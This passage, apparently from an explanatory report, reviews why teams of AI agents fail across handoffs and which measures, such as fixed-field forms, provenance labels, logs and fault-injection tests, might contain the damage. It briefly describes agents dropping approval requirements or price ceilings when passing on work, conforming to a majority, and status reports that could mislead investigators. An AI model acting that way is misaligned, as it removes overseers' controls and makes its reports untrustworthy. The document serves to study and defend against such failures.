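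*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes failures that such a record should make easier to find. Agents sometimes dropped or changed a condition, such as a price ceiling or the need for approval, when they passed work on. In other cases, nobody could connect an action with the instruction that had authorised it. The paper suggests that many of these problems call for changes to the protocol, such as adding fields that record where information came from.

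The advantage is greatest when agents belong to different organisations, because each organisation usually keeps its own logs. Reid and colleagues propose that every participant sign a record of its agents' actions and that all participants share a log nobody can alter unnoticed. They acknowledge that a signature commits the signer to an account of an action but doesn't prove that the action took place.

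These benefits are inferred from how contracts work, not measured. A record can't resolve a dispute about terms that nobody wrote down. If the council's original request never mentioned official sources, every contract below it could be consistent and every agent could have complied. The record would then lead back to the council. The record could also mislead an investigator who took the contractors' own status reports at face value.

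### Measures to contain the damage

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote their report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026. They distinguish systems in which one organisation controls every agent, systems in which several organisations agree on common rules, and open environments without shared rules. The measures in the table are for the first and simplest case. The evidence includes studies that Reid and colleagues cite and results from elsewhere in this section.

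| Measure | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pass on work in forms with fixed fields | Barrak found that later agents seldom corrected early errors, and GitHub's engineers blamed unreliable handoffs on missing structure | A well-filled form can contain a wrong answer |
| A separate check compares the final result with the original task | Reviewers in the code repair study missed flaws that began in the plan | The original task may not state everything that matters |
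| The designer uses different models | Models often share wrong answers, even across developers | A mix of models didn't stop the search for the invented contacts |
| Agents answer before they see each other's answers, or one has to disagree | Experiments found that models conform to a majority | Neither method helps if all the agents start with the same mistake |
| Software checks work between stages | A scanner and a scoring rule found 170 silent failures that tests had missed | About a third of the runs they flagged were false alarms |
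| Shared files carry a label showing who made them and from what | The empty contact file misled agents that couldn't see its origin | Agents have to read the labels and act on them |
| The system can return to an earlier saved state | Reid and colleagues cite no test | Someone has to know which state was still sound |
| Logs cover every action, and each agent has a lasting identity | An industry standard requires such logs | Logs help to explain a failure but don't prevent it |

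Most of this evidence shows that a problem exists, not that the proposed measure solves it. The studies of conformity, for example, show that agents give way to a majority. Reid and colleagues recommend several prompts to counter this, including one that introduces a dissenting agent, but they don't report how much each improves the final answer. Similarly, the evidence for fixed forms shows that errors pass easily from one stage to the next, but not how many errors a form would stop.

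An example from Reid and colleagues shows the limits of using forms between organisations. A buyer's agent sends an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads 18 crates on 3 July. Every field is complete and in the right format, so an automatic check would accept the order. The organisations have to agree on what each field means as well as on its format.

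Reid and colleagues recommend tests that could provide some of the missing evidence. A tester deliberately puts faults, such as corrupted results or contradictory information, into a complete system and measures whether the system contains them, spreads them or recovers. For the flood report, the tester could replace the official estimates with newspaper figures, run the team with and without a particular safeguard, and count how often the wrong figures reach the council.
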